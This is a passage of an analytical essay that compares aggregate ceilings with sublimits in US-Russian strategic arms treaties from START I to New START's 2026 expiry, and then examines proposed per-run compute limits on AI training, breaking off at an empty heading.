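The argument over sea-launched cruise missiles was especially fierce. Akhromeyev had heard that the United States planned several thousand, some with nuclear warheads, and he told Nitze there could be no START treaty without limits on these missiles. Moscow proposed a limit of 400 for each side. American negotiators said they could not verify such a limit, because a navy could shield its warheads from detectors or swap conventional missiles for nuclear ones after an inspection. The treaty left these missiles out, and each side declared separately that it would deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear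 ones.

Each side's position on bomber weapons changed as the other limits changed. At Reykjavik the Americans wanted a limit on cruise missiles, and Akhromeyev opposed it because he hoped to use the spare bomber allowance for ballistic missile warheads. The ceiling of 4,900 on those warheads ruled that out, but a side with many bombers could still give up missile warheads and add cruise missiles. This suited the Americans. Moscow now wanted to limit cruise missiles to 1,100, which would have prevented the exchange because the two limits added up to the overall ceiling of 6,000.

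The common account is still partly right. Akhromeyev and Obukhov both offered to do without separate limits on ICBMs and SLBMs if the Americans did the same, so the Soviet limit on submarine warheads was probably a bargaining counter. The Americans never offered to give up a sublimit on Soviet ICBMs in return for having no sublimit on their own SLBMs.

### The limits in START I

George Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Moscow on 31 July 1991. The table lists the final limits from NTI's *START I Treaty*, and the side each would constrain in practice.

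| What START I limited | Limit for each side | Constrained in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers | 1,600 | Both |
| Heavy ICBMs | 154 | Soviet Union only |
| All warheads, under the treaty's counting rules | 6,000 | Both |
| Warheads on ICBMs and SLBMs | 4,900 | Both |
| Warheads on heavy ICBMs | 1,540 | Soviet Union only |
| Warheads on mobile ICBMs | 1,100 | Soviet Union only |
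| Throw weight of ICBMs and SLBMs | 3,600 tonnes | Soviet Union only |

The United States had no heavy missiles by the treaty's definition. It could have built mobile missiles, and the treaty treated the MX as a mobile type for reciprocity. After the signing, however, it chose not to deploy any, as the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* (2022) explains. In 1985 American officials had estimated American throw weight at less than 1,900 tonnes and Soviet throw weight at more than 5,400, so a ceiling of 3,600 required no American reductions.

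SALT II's limits sat one inside another, but two of START's sat side by side. A warhead could not count as both heavy and mobile, because the treaty banned mobile launchers for heavy missiles. Write h for warheads on heavy ICBMs, m for those on mobile ICBMs, n for those on all other ballistic missiles and b for those counted on bombers:

h ≤ 1,540
m ≤ 1,100
h + m + n ≤ 4,900
h + m + n + b ≤ 6,000

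If the Soviet Union filled the first two limits, it would have 2,640 warheads on heavy and mobile ICBMs. It could put another 2,260 on other missiles, and all of these could be on ICBMs in silos. Under the limit Nitze had wanted, only 660 of them could have been. By refusing a general limit on ICBM warheads, Moscow kept the freedom to put 1,600 more warheads on ICBMs in silos, though by Akhromeyev's account it did not intend to do so.

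Mobile missiles, unlike heavy ones, worried the Americans because they were hard to count. They were also hard to destroy, but that made them less tempting targets in a crisis. The Americans first wanted to ban mobile ICBMs and later agreed to consider a small number if inspectors could check it. In March 1988 Obukhov offered a limit of 800 launchers, and Nitze asked whether limiting warheads would be better. Eight hundred launchers could hold 800 warheads if they all carried the single-warhead SS-25, or 8,000 if they all carried the ten-warhead SS-24. The final limit of 1,100 warheads allowed 1,100 SS-25s or 110 SS-24s.

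START limited heavy missiles to 154 and their warheads to 1,540, which is exactly ten per missile. With a warhead limit alone, the Soviet Union might have kept all 308 of its heavy missiles with five warheads each, and put the other five back on each missile in a crisis. The missile limit prevented this. START also banned removing warheads from heavy missiles so that they counted for fewer, a practice called "downloading". For other missiles, each side could download up to 1,250 warheads in total. The Soviet Union immediately used 896 of its allowance by counting each of its SS-N-18 submarine missiles as three warheads instead of seven.

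### How the bomber rule favoured bombers

START had no sublimit on bombers or their weapons, and it counted those weapons leniently. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it carried. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads but could carry up to 20 of the missiles. A Soviet one counted as 8 but could carry up to 16. These lower counts applied to the first 150 such American bombers and the first 180 such Soviet ones. Each additional bomber counted as the number of cruise missiles it was equipped to carry.

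Suppose the United States scrapped 50 MX missiles, with ten warheads each, and equipped 50 more B-52s with 20 cruise missiles each:

| | Delivery vehicles | Warheads counted | Weapons actually carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MX missiles | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| 50 B-52s | 50 | 500 | 1,000 |

The United States would have twice as many weapons while using the same number of places under both overall ceilings. It would also free 500 places under the 4,900 ceiling on missile warheads. If it then equipped all 150 bombers that qualified for the lower count, they could carry 3,000 cruise missiles and count as 1,500. A country that wanted the most weapons the treaty allowed would therefore choose bombers over missiles, although no rule required it.

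This was why the two sides argued so long over how many cruise missiles to count for each bomber. In December 1987 the Americans wanted to count six, and by March 1988 they had moved to ten. Obukhov proposed 28 for a B-52 and 22 for a B-1, which the Soviets reckoned was the most each could carry. A side with 4,900 missile warheads had 1,100 left under the ceiling for its bombers. That was enough for 183 B-52s with cruise missiles under the first American rule, 39 under the Soviet one and 110 under the final one. Moscow had offered to drop its limit of 1,100 on bomber weapons if Washington accepted the high count, which would have had much the same effect.

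Lehman argued that nobody could know how many missiles a bomber carried on a given day, because crews traded weapons for fuel and equipment. Nitze added that one heavy bomber was worth less than one MX, because bombers had to get past Soviet air defences, which no treaty limited. Akhromeyev replied that American bombers could use bases in Spain and Guam, so they needed less fuel and could carry more missiles than Soviet bombers, which had to fly from Soviet territory and back.

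Nitze had the better case for some discount, since bombers are too slow to be good weapons for a surprise attack on silos. But nothing in the negotiations shows that half was the right discount for cruise missiles, or that a bomber full of bombs was equivalent to a single warhead. The rule also meant that a force counted as 6,000 warheads under the treaty could actually have thousands more.

### Why Moscow agreed to halve its heavy missiles

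At Reykjavik, Akhromeyev offered to halve the heavy missiles to 154, almost the same cut that Carter had sought and Gromyko had refused in 1977.

The offer was partly meant to avoid other sublimits, as Akhromeyev had made clear to Nitze. Moscow later accepted limits on all missile warheads and on warheads on mobile missiles, but it avoided a limit on ICBM warheads as a whole.

The other terms were also more even than Carter's. Gorbachev had proposed halving every kind of weapon on both sides, so the cut in heavy missiles no longer looked like a demand aimed only at the Soviet Union. Both countries would reduce their vehicles and warheads to the same totals.

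The Soviet Union kept the right to improve its remaining heavy missiles. In March 1988 the Americans asked for a ban on new types of heavy missile, on modernising the existing type and on flight tests, so that the force would disappear as it aged. The Soviets accepted only the ban on new types. Nitze complained that they could then keep a heavy force indefinitely while the United States had no right to one. The treaty followed the Soviet position. The Soviet Union was already deploying an improved SS-18, and it also had the new SS-24, which carried as many warheads as the SS-18 and could move by rail.

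Soviet leaders also tied cuts in offensive weapons to limits on missile defence. In 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences, some of them in space. Soviet leaders offered to make the cuts if both sides promised not to withdraw for a fixed period from the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. Nazarkin suspects that the idea came from military and industrial officials who thought ten years would be enough to develop ways to penetrate American defences. The condition made particular sense for cuts in heavy missiles, since a country that expects to face defences has more use for missiles that can carry many warheads and decoys.

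Moscow never got that promise. In September 1989 it dropped the demand and said it would sign START if both sides continued to observe the 1972 treaty. By then the draft had included the halving of the heavy missiles for almost two years, and Soviet negotiators did not try to withdraw it.

The treaty gave each side seven years to meet its final limits. Its intermediate stages covered only the totals and missile warheads, so the Soviet Union could have left its heavy missiles until last. To prevent this, it promised in a separate letter to eliminate at least 22 SS-18 launchers a year (Federation of American Scientists, *START*, 1991). Seven years at that rate would remove 154 launchers. The 1,540 warheads on the remaining SS-18s could threaten 770 silos at two warheads each, about three quarters of the American ICBM force of 1986, and the Soviet Union could still aim warheads from its other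 ICBMs at the rest.

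## From START II to the end of New START, 1992–2026

START I halved the number of Soviet heavy missiles but still allowed MIRVs on ICBMs. In January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union broke up, Bush proposed eliminating all land-based MIRVs. If Russia and its neighbours scrapped theirs, the United States would do the same and cut its submarine warheads by about a third. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, agreed to the outline in June, and he and Bush signed START II on 3 January 1993.

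The table compares START II's final limits with those of the two treaties that followed. The figures for the later two come from *The New START Treaty* (Woolf 2010), a report for Congress.

| | START II (1993, never in force) | Moscow Treaty (2002) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | no new limit | none | 700 deployed, 800 with non-deployed launchers and bombers |
| All warheads | 3,000–3,500 | 1,700–2,200 | 1,550 |
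| MIRVed ICBMs | 0 | none | none |
| Heavy ICBMs | 0 | none | none |
| Warheads on submarines | 1,700–1,750 | none | none |

### A sublimit of zero

START II set the sublimit on MIRVed ICBMs at zero, so that an attack on silos would again have used more missiles than it destroyed. Each side could still choose its own mix of single-warhead ICBMs, bombers and submarine missiles, with no more than 1,750 warheads on the submarine missiles.

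Each government accepted a kind of limit it had resisted in the 1980s. In the data they exchanged for START I, dated September 1990, MIRVed ICBMs carried 5,958 of the 10,271 Soviet warheads (58 percent) and 2,000 of the 10,563 American ones (19 percent), so the ban mainly affected Russia. The submarine limit mainly affected the United States, which would have had to give up 70 percent of its 5,760 submarine warheads, compared with 38 percent of the Soviet Union's 2,804.

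But the American cuts were much easier to reverse. The United States planned to keep 500 Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each instead of three, and 336 Trident missiles with five warheads each instead of eight. If relations worsened, it could put about 2,000 warheads back on missiles it already had. Russia would have had to destroy its SS-18s. It could have kept 105 SS-19s with one warhead each, and put small missiles in 90 of the SS-18 silos after pouring five metres of concrete into the bottom of each silo.

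### The Russian objection

Russian critics complained that the treaty would force their country to rebuild its missile force when it had little money. To match an American force of 3,500 warheads, Russia could have put 1,750 at sea and would have needed another 1,750 on bombers and single-warhead ICBMs. In the late 1990s its bombers could carry about 800 cruise missiles, and it had about 360 single-warhead SS-25s. With the 105 SS-19s, Russia was still nearly 500 warheads short, so it would have needed nearly 500 new single-warhead missiles. It was then deploying about ten a year of its new ICBM, the Topol-M. If each new missile could have carried four warheads, about 120 would have been enough.

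Russia could have saved the money by staying below the limit, but then it would have had a smaller force than the United States. Supporters of the treaty replied that the SS-18s were ageing and came from a factory in Ukraine, so Russia would soon lose them anyway. But Russia extended the missiles' service lives and still had some in 2025.

In March 1997 Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton tried to meet the objection. They agreed to aim for a third treaty with a total of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, so that Russia would need fewer new missiles. They also agreed to move START II's final deadline from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007.

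The US Senate had approved START II in January 1996, by 87 votes to 4. The Russian parliament did not approve it until April 2000, and attached conditions. The treaty would take effect only if the Senate also approved the new deadline and a set of 1997 agreements on missile defence, which the Senate never did. On 13 June 2002 the United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

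### The Moscow Treaty

By then the two governments had signed a much simpler agreement, the Moscow Treaty of May 2002. In it, President George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, set one limit of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads for each side. Each side could decide the composition of its own force. The treaty did not limit missiles or bombers, require either side to destroy anything, or define how to count a warhead, and it had no inspections of its own.

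The Moscow Treaty's limit was close to a pure aggregate ceiling, and a weak one. Bush had announced the same range six months earlier as an American plan that did not depend on a treaty. The limit was to apply only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. It never applied, because New START replaced the treaty when it entered into force in February 2011.

START I, including its sublimits on heavy and mobile missiles, remained in force alongside the Moscow Treaty. The sublimits lapsed when START I expired on 5 December 2009, and no later treaty revived them.

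### New START

President Barack Obama and his Russian counterpart, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in April 2010. It had three limits:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers
- 800 ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not

The limit of 800 covered empty silos and submarine tubes as well as loaded ones, so neither side could keep a large reserve of launchers to load in a crisis. The limit of 700 within it depended on whether weapons were deployed, not on their type, so a country could have put all 1,550 warheads on heavy ICBMs.

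American officials presented this freedom as an advantage. The State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, in *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* (2010), said the treaty left the United States free "to determine for ourselves the structure of our strategic forces". The Council of American Ambassadors' *Key Facts About the New START Treaty* says each party has the same right.

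The counting rules also gave each side more choice. START I had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, while New START counted the warheads each missile actually carried, so a side could load two missiles of the same type differently. New START also undercounted bomber weapons by more than START I had. A B-52 with 20 cruise missiles, which START I had usually counted as ten warheads, now counted as one. The bureau calculated its figure of a 74 percent cut from START's limit by comparing 1,550 with 6,000, without adjusting for these differences.

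### Why the sublimits disappeared

Woolf gives two reasons for the change. American officials worried less about Cold War models of how a crisis might lead to a first strike, and they wanted to keep their own options open. She adds that both governments cared less about closing every loophole in the treaty than about continuing to cooperate.

Lower totals had also made the old sublimits almost useless. START I had allowed 1,540 warheads on heavy ICBMs, ten fewer than New START allowed in total. A new sublimit would have had to be far lower to have much effect. If negotiators had kept heavy missiles at the same share of the total, for example, the limit would have been about 400 warheads, or 40 SS-18s. Russia still had more than 40 in 2011, so it would have had to cut its force. In the 1980s Moscow had answered such demands by asking for limits on American submarines and bombers, and it would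 probably have done so again.

### The debate of 2010

When the Senate considered New START, critics objected that it no longer singled out heavy and MIRVed ICBMs. American negotiators had treated these missiles as the most dangerous Soviet weapons for more than 30 years, and START II would have banned them. Russia was preparing to deploy the Yars, a MIRVed relative of the Topol-M, and planning a new heavy missile to replace the SS-18, both of which New START allowed. Some critics also feared that missiles on railway cars might not be covered by the limits, so the Senate attached a statement that they would count toward them.

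Woolf also records a second complaint from critics, that Russia was likely to reduce its forces even without a treaty. The United States would then be giving up weapons in return for cuts Russia would have made anyway.

Supporters answered that lower totals and the freedom to choose the mix of American forces were worth more than the old sublimits. START II's ban had never taken effect, so New START did not remove any protection the ban had provided. The treaty would also bring back inspections, which had stopped when START I expired. The Senate approved it on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The limits took effect seven years after the treaty entered into force.

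The data the two governments exchanged allow a check on the second complaint.

| | Limit from February 2018 | US, February 2011 | US, September 2022 | Russia, February 2011 | Russia, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,420 | 1,537 | 1,549 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 659 | 521 | 540 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 800 | 865 | 759 |

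The critics were right about the starting point. On the day the treaty entered into force, Russia was already below two of the three limits, while the United States was above all of them. But Russia's deployed warheads rose to 1,796 by September 2016, before the limits took effect, and fell to 1,444 by February 2018, when they did. In 2022 Russia was one warhead below the limit. The numbers vary as submarines come in for repairs, but the warhead limit was probably constraining Russia by then.

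### How each side used its freedom

The United States chose to take MIRVs off its ICBMs. Obama's administration announced in 2010 that each Minuteman III would carry one warhead, which it said would make a crisis more stable, and the Air Force finished the change in 2014. New START did not require this, because it set no limit on the warheads carried by any one missile, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends* attributes the single warheads to the treaty. The treaty's overall ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads did discourage MIRVs on land. Three warheads on each of 400 Minutemen would have used 1,200 of them and left 350 for all the submarines and bombers.

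The American plan exactly matched the vehicle limits. It had 400 ICBMs, 240 SLBMs and 60 bombers deployed, a total of 700. Including non-deployed systems, it had 454 ICBM launchers, 280 SLBM launchers and 66 bombers, a total of 800. To reach these totals, the Navy disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, and the Air Force converted 30 B-52s (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026, *After New START*) to carry only conventional weapons.

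Russia went the other way and replaced single-warhead SS-25s with the Yars, which can carry several warheads. The result was roughly the opposite of what START II had required. Estimates for 2025 by Hans Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists show how different the two forces remained:

| | US | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads deployed on ICBMs | 400 | about 870 |
| Warheads deployed on SLBMs | about 970 | about 640 |
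| Share of missile warheads on land | 29% | 58% |

In 1990, 30 percent of American missile warheads and 70 percent of Soviet ones were based on land. Twenty years of inducements and pressure to move warheads to sea had some effect on Russia, but most of its missile warheads were still on land.

Even so, the threat to American silos had shrunk a great deal. The United States kept 450 silos for its operational force, 50 of them empty. An attacker who did not know which were empty would need 900 warheads to aim two at each silo, and Russia's deployed ICBMs carried slightly fewer than that. In 1984, with SALT II's sublimits in place, the Soviet Union had more than five warheads on MIRVed ICBMs for each American silo. A low total with no sublimits thus protected the silos better than a high total with four nested limits had.

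The protection depended on Russia leaving many of its missiles partly loaded. Kristensen and colleagues estimated that Russia's roughly 330 ICBMs could carry about 1,250 warheads if fully loaded, or nearly three for each American silo. The treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads prevented this only if Russia kept enough of them at sea.

A ban on land-based MIRVs would also not have covered the Trident II, a submarine missile that entered service in 1990 and, unlike those of the 1970s, is accurate enough to destroy silos. From Moscow's point of view, most of the American weapons that could threaten its silos were at sea.

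### The expiry in February 2026

The two governments extended New START in 2021 for five years, the longest extension it allowed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, stopped exchanging data and refused inspections, but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired if Washington did the same. President Donald Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

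New START expired on 5 February 2026. In a post quoted by PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*, Trump called it a "badly negotiated deal" that was "being grossly violated" and said American experts should work on a better one. Just before the expiry, officials had reportedly met in Abu Dhabi and discussed an informal six-month arrangement. On 11 February, Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them.

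FAS's *The Aftermath* calls this the first time since 1972 without a treaty cap on strategic weapons. Legally, there was an earlier gap, because the Interim Agreement expired in 1977, SALT II never entered into force and START I did so only in December 1994. For much of those 17 years the two governments relied on promises like the one Lavrov repeated. But each could then check the other's launchers by satellite, while New START's main limit applied to warheads inside missiles, which are much harder to count without inspections.

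The United States has prepared to exceed the limits but has not announced that it will. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said the treaty had placed "unilateral constraints" on Washington, TRT World reported. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the command in charge of the Air Force's ICBMs and bombers says it can put several warheads on its Minuteman missiles and make every B-52 nuclear-capable again. The Navy could also reopen the missile tubes it disabled.

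Measured against the American force of September 2022, these steps would affect the old limits differently:

| Step | Deployed warheads (limit 1,550) | Deployed vehicles (limit 700) | All launchers and bombers (limit 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force of September 2022 | 1,420 | 659 | 800 |
| Restore 30 B-52s | 1,450 | 689 | 830 |
| Reopen 56 submarine tubes, with four warheads in each | 1,644 | 715 | 856 |
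| Put three warheads on 400 Minutemen | 2,220 | 659 | 800 |

Each row after the first shows one step taken alone. The Minuteman option adds the most warheads and would reverse the American decision to keep MIRVs off land-based missiles.

Russian officials have become more critical while keeping their offer open. In July Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said that Washington had chosen an arms race by declining to observe the limits (Vedomosti, *Рябков*, 2026). Later that month Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, acknowledged that the Americans were not yet talking about adding warheads, but said they had confirmed they were ready to use their spare capacity (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). By September the Kremlin's spokesman was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

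### Sublimits in the current proposals

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping, China's leader, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Six days later Yuri Ushakov, a Kremlin aide, said the three foreign ministries would continue working on the subjects of the summit, possibly including nuclear risks, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026).

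None of the three governments has publicly proposed a new limit on MIRVed or heavy ICBMs. Russia's offer would keep New START's three limits unchanged. The American demands concern which weapons and countries a treaty covers. Liang reports that DiNanno wanted to include all Russian nuclear weapons and to address the growth of China's arsenal. He called Russia's lead in shorter-range tactical weapons, which New START did not count, an "intolerable disadvantage".

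China has refused to join talks on reductions. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to the Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). An equal ceiling for all three would either allow China to expand its arsenal several times over or require deep cuts from the other two. Freedom to mix would not help, because the forces differ in size, not just composition.

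If a treaty also covered tactical weapons, negotiators would again have to choose between a single ceiling and a ceiling with sublimits. Under a single ceiling on all warheads, Russia could keep its lead in tactical weapons by giving up strategic ones. In 2012, Steven Pifer and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution instead suggested a ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads of all kinds, with a sublimit of 1,000 on deployed strategic warheads. The sublimit would restrain long-range weapons, while tactical weapons could make up the rest of the total.

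American officials now have more reason to want the sublimit to apply to the other side's weapons. In August 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, called the shorter-range weapons of America's adversaries "the most destabilizing nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). His predecessors had used the same argument against the SS-18. But the Pentagon is planning a larger role for its own tactical weapons, so an equal limit could constrain the United States too.

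## Proposed limits on single AI training runs, 2023–2026

In November 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty to limit AI compute. What they called a global compute cap would have banned the development of any AI system that took more than an agreed amount of computation. Despite its name, the cap was a limit on each training run rather than an aggregate ceiling.

Governments were also starting to use the size of training runs, though mainly to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. An American rule of January 2025 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

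### The draft agreement of November 2025

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until developers could build such AI safely, which might take decades.

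Three of the draft's limits apply to training runs. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of data. Post-training is any later training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. A fourth limit applies to clusters of chips, which are measured against the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs up to 990 trillion operations a second.

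| Limit | What happens above it | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | The developer must report the run in advance and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site | Models of this size have seemed harmless, and hobbyists would not reach it by accident |
| 10²³ operations of post-training | Ban | Nobody can recall large models that developers have already released, but governments can prevent large changes to them |
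| 10²⁴ operations in any training run | Ban | It is slightly below the leading models of August 2025 and leaves a margin for better algorithms |
| 16 H100s, or equivalent, in one cluster | The chips must be at a declared site that inspectors monitor | So many chips cost about $500,000, and individuals rarely own them |

Nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues chose a low number for the ban. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, had used three times that number of operations. The reporting limit would also let the coalition's technical body watch runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to see whether algorithms were improving despite the agreement, and lower the limits if they were.

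The draft also has a counting rule for number formats, under which operations on shorter, less precise numbers count in full. Many chips perform these operations faster, and a developer might claim that they should count for less.

The limit on clusters supports the limits on runs, because a small cluster takes a long time to finish a large run. At half its maximum speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would need about 15 days for 10²² operations, five months for 10²³ and four years for 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster is therefore nearly useless for training a banned new model, but someone patient could use one to break the limit on post-training.

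### Limits that do not add up

The limit on post-training is the closest thing in the draft to a nested sublimit. Every post-training run is also a training run, so it has to meet both limits, just as an SS-18 launcher counted toward both 820 and 1,200 under SALT II. The resemblance ends there, because SALT II limited sums. Write r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the operations in a developer's training runs. A per-run limit R requires

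r₁ ≤ R, r₂ ≤ R, r₃ ≤ R, ...

and leaves the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + ... free. A developer who has just finished a run of 9 × 10²³ operations has used up no allowance and can ask inspectors to approve another.

The draft is less clear about several runs on the same model. Scher and colleagues describe the ban as applying to total training operations, but do not specify in their definitions whether successive rounds of post-training count together. If each round counts separately, a developer could put 5 × 10²³ operations of post-training into an old model in five runs.

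Neither the main text nor the articles on training and chips cap a country's total compute. The coalition would track new chips and check how their owners used them, but a country could keep buying them and use them to run existing models. The nuclear precedent that Scher and colleagues cite, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, similarly limited each underground test to 150 kilotons but did not limit the number of tests.

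Without a cap on the total, a country could break the agreement quickly. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at half its maximum speed, would reach 10²⁴ operations in under six hours and 10²⁶ in about 23 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the chips in existence might give other countries too little time to react, but they accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI.

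### The case for run size as a measure of danger

A per-run limit makes sense only if large runs are a good enough sign of dangerous models. The argument has five premises:

1. More capable models are more dangerous, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.
2. Larger runs produce more capable models.
3. The operations counted in a run include most of the compute that made the model capable.
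4. The number of operations needed for a given capability falls slowly enough for a limit to stay useful.
5. Large runs need so many chips that other countries can detect them.

Capabilities are hard to predict, and this premise is stronger than the other four. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they limit operations because a developer can estimate those in advance. Prediction was not much easier a year later. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he expected transformative new capabilities but did not know what they would be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

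### Stronger models from smaller runs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, wrote in an article with Google DeepMind staff that when the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, and more of it reliably produced better models. Reinforcement learning has since weakened the link between run size and capability. OpenAI probably built o1, its first reasoning model, by giving GPT-4o further training, which raised the score on a test of difficult science questions from 48 to 77 percent. This training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and Epoch AI believes that the same amount of extra pretraining would have made almost no difference.

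Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that progress came from larger pretraining runs. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-5, which used less training compute than the older and weaker GPT-4.5, according to an analysis by Epoch AI.

This evidence also supports the draft's separate limit on post-training. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, which raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent. The reinforcement learning took roughly 6 × 10²³ operations, about a fifth as much compute as the pretraining. The post-training limit of 10²³ would have prevented this training, but a limit of 10²⁴ alone would have allowed it if the post-training counted as a separate run.

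The strongest evidence against high thresholds came on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that some of these models had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

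The figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, so uncounted reinforcement learning does not explain it. But the figure is only for "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, might well have used more. He guessed that one version of Fable took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If that is right, the largest runs still produced the best models, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would catch those but miss many that were nearly as good.

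The disclosure does much less to undermine MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations can still far exceed that limit, and Anthropic did not say that any of its leading models came close to meeting it.

### Compute outside the count

A developer can also improve a model with compute used outside that model's own training run. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Most rules count only the student's training. If the same ratio held for modern models, which one example cannot establish, a student trained with 9 × 10²³ operations could have most of the ability of a teacher trained with 3 × 10²⁵.

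Developers also train models on text that other models have written. Producing this synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The EU counts this compute, while President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not. Current rules don't count the compute needed for reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. After training, a developer can make a model more useful by giving it tools such as a web browser or a place to run code, without adding any training operations.

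MIRI's draft closes some of these gaps. Its definition of a training run covers reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Any run above 10²² operations may use only techniques on an approved list, and the coalition could leave distillation off that list. Inspectors do not check runs below 10²² operations, but a student model trained with so little compute would probably be much weaker. The draft does little about tools, because it allows people to keep using existing models.

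An incomplete count of compute may be good enough for rules that only select models for closer study. Epoch AI suggests using compute to find models that deserve scrutiny and then testing what they can do. A ban needs a better measure, since no later test will correct mistakes in the measurement.

### Falling compute needs

As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to train a model to the same capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number falls to a third of its previous level each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated a faster fall, to about a sixth each year. The table applies both rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today.

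| Years from now | Operations needed if they fall to a third each year | Operations needed if they fall to a sixth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |

Developers could train such a model within MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ after a little over four years at the slower rate, or about two and a half years at the faster one. The limit on clusters would weaken just as quickly. To give the same protection, it would have to fall from 16 H100s to one after two and a half years at the slower rate, or about 19 months at the faster one. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary computers would eventually be enough to train such a model.

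These are averages, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much.

The table may understate the limit's effect, because many algorithmic improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a technique that saves about a tenth of the effort at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The numbers are invented, but if the pattern is common, developers confined to small runs would lose some of the benefit of better algorithms. They would also find it harder to discover techniques that work only at large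 scale.

### Whether other countries could detect the runs

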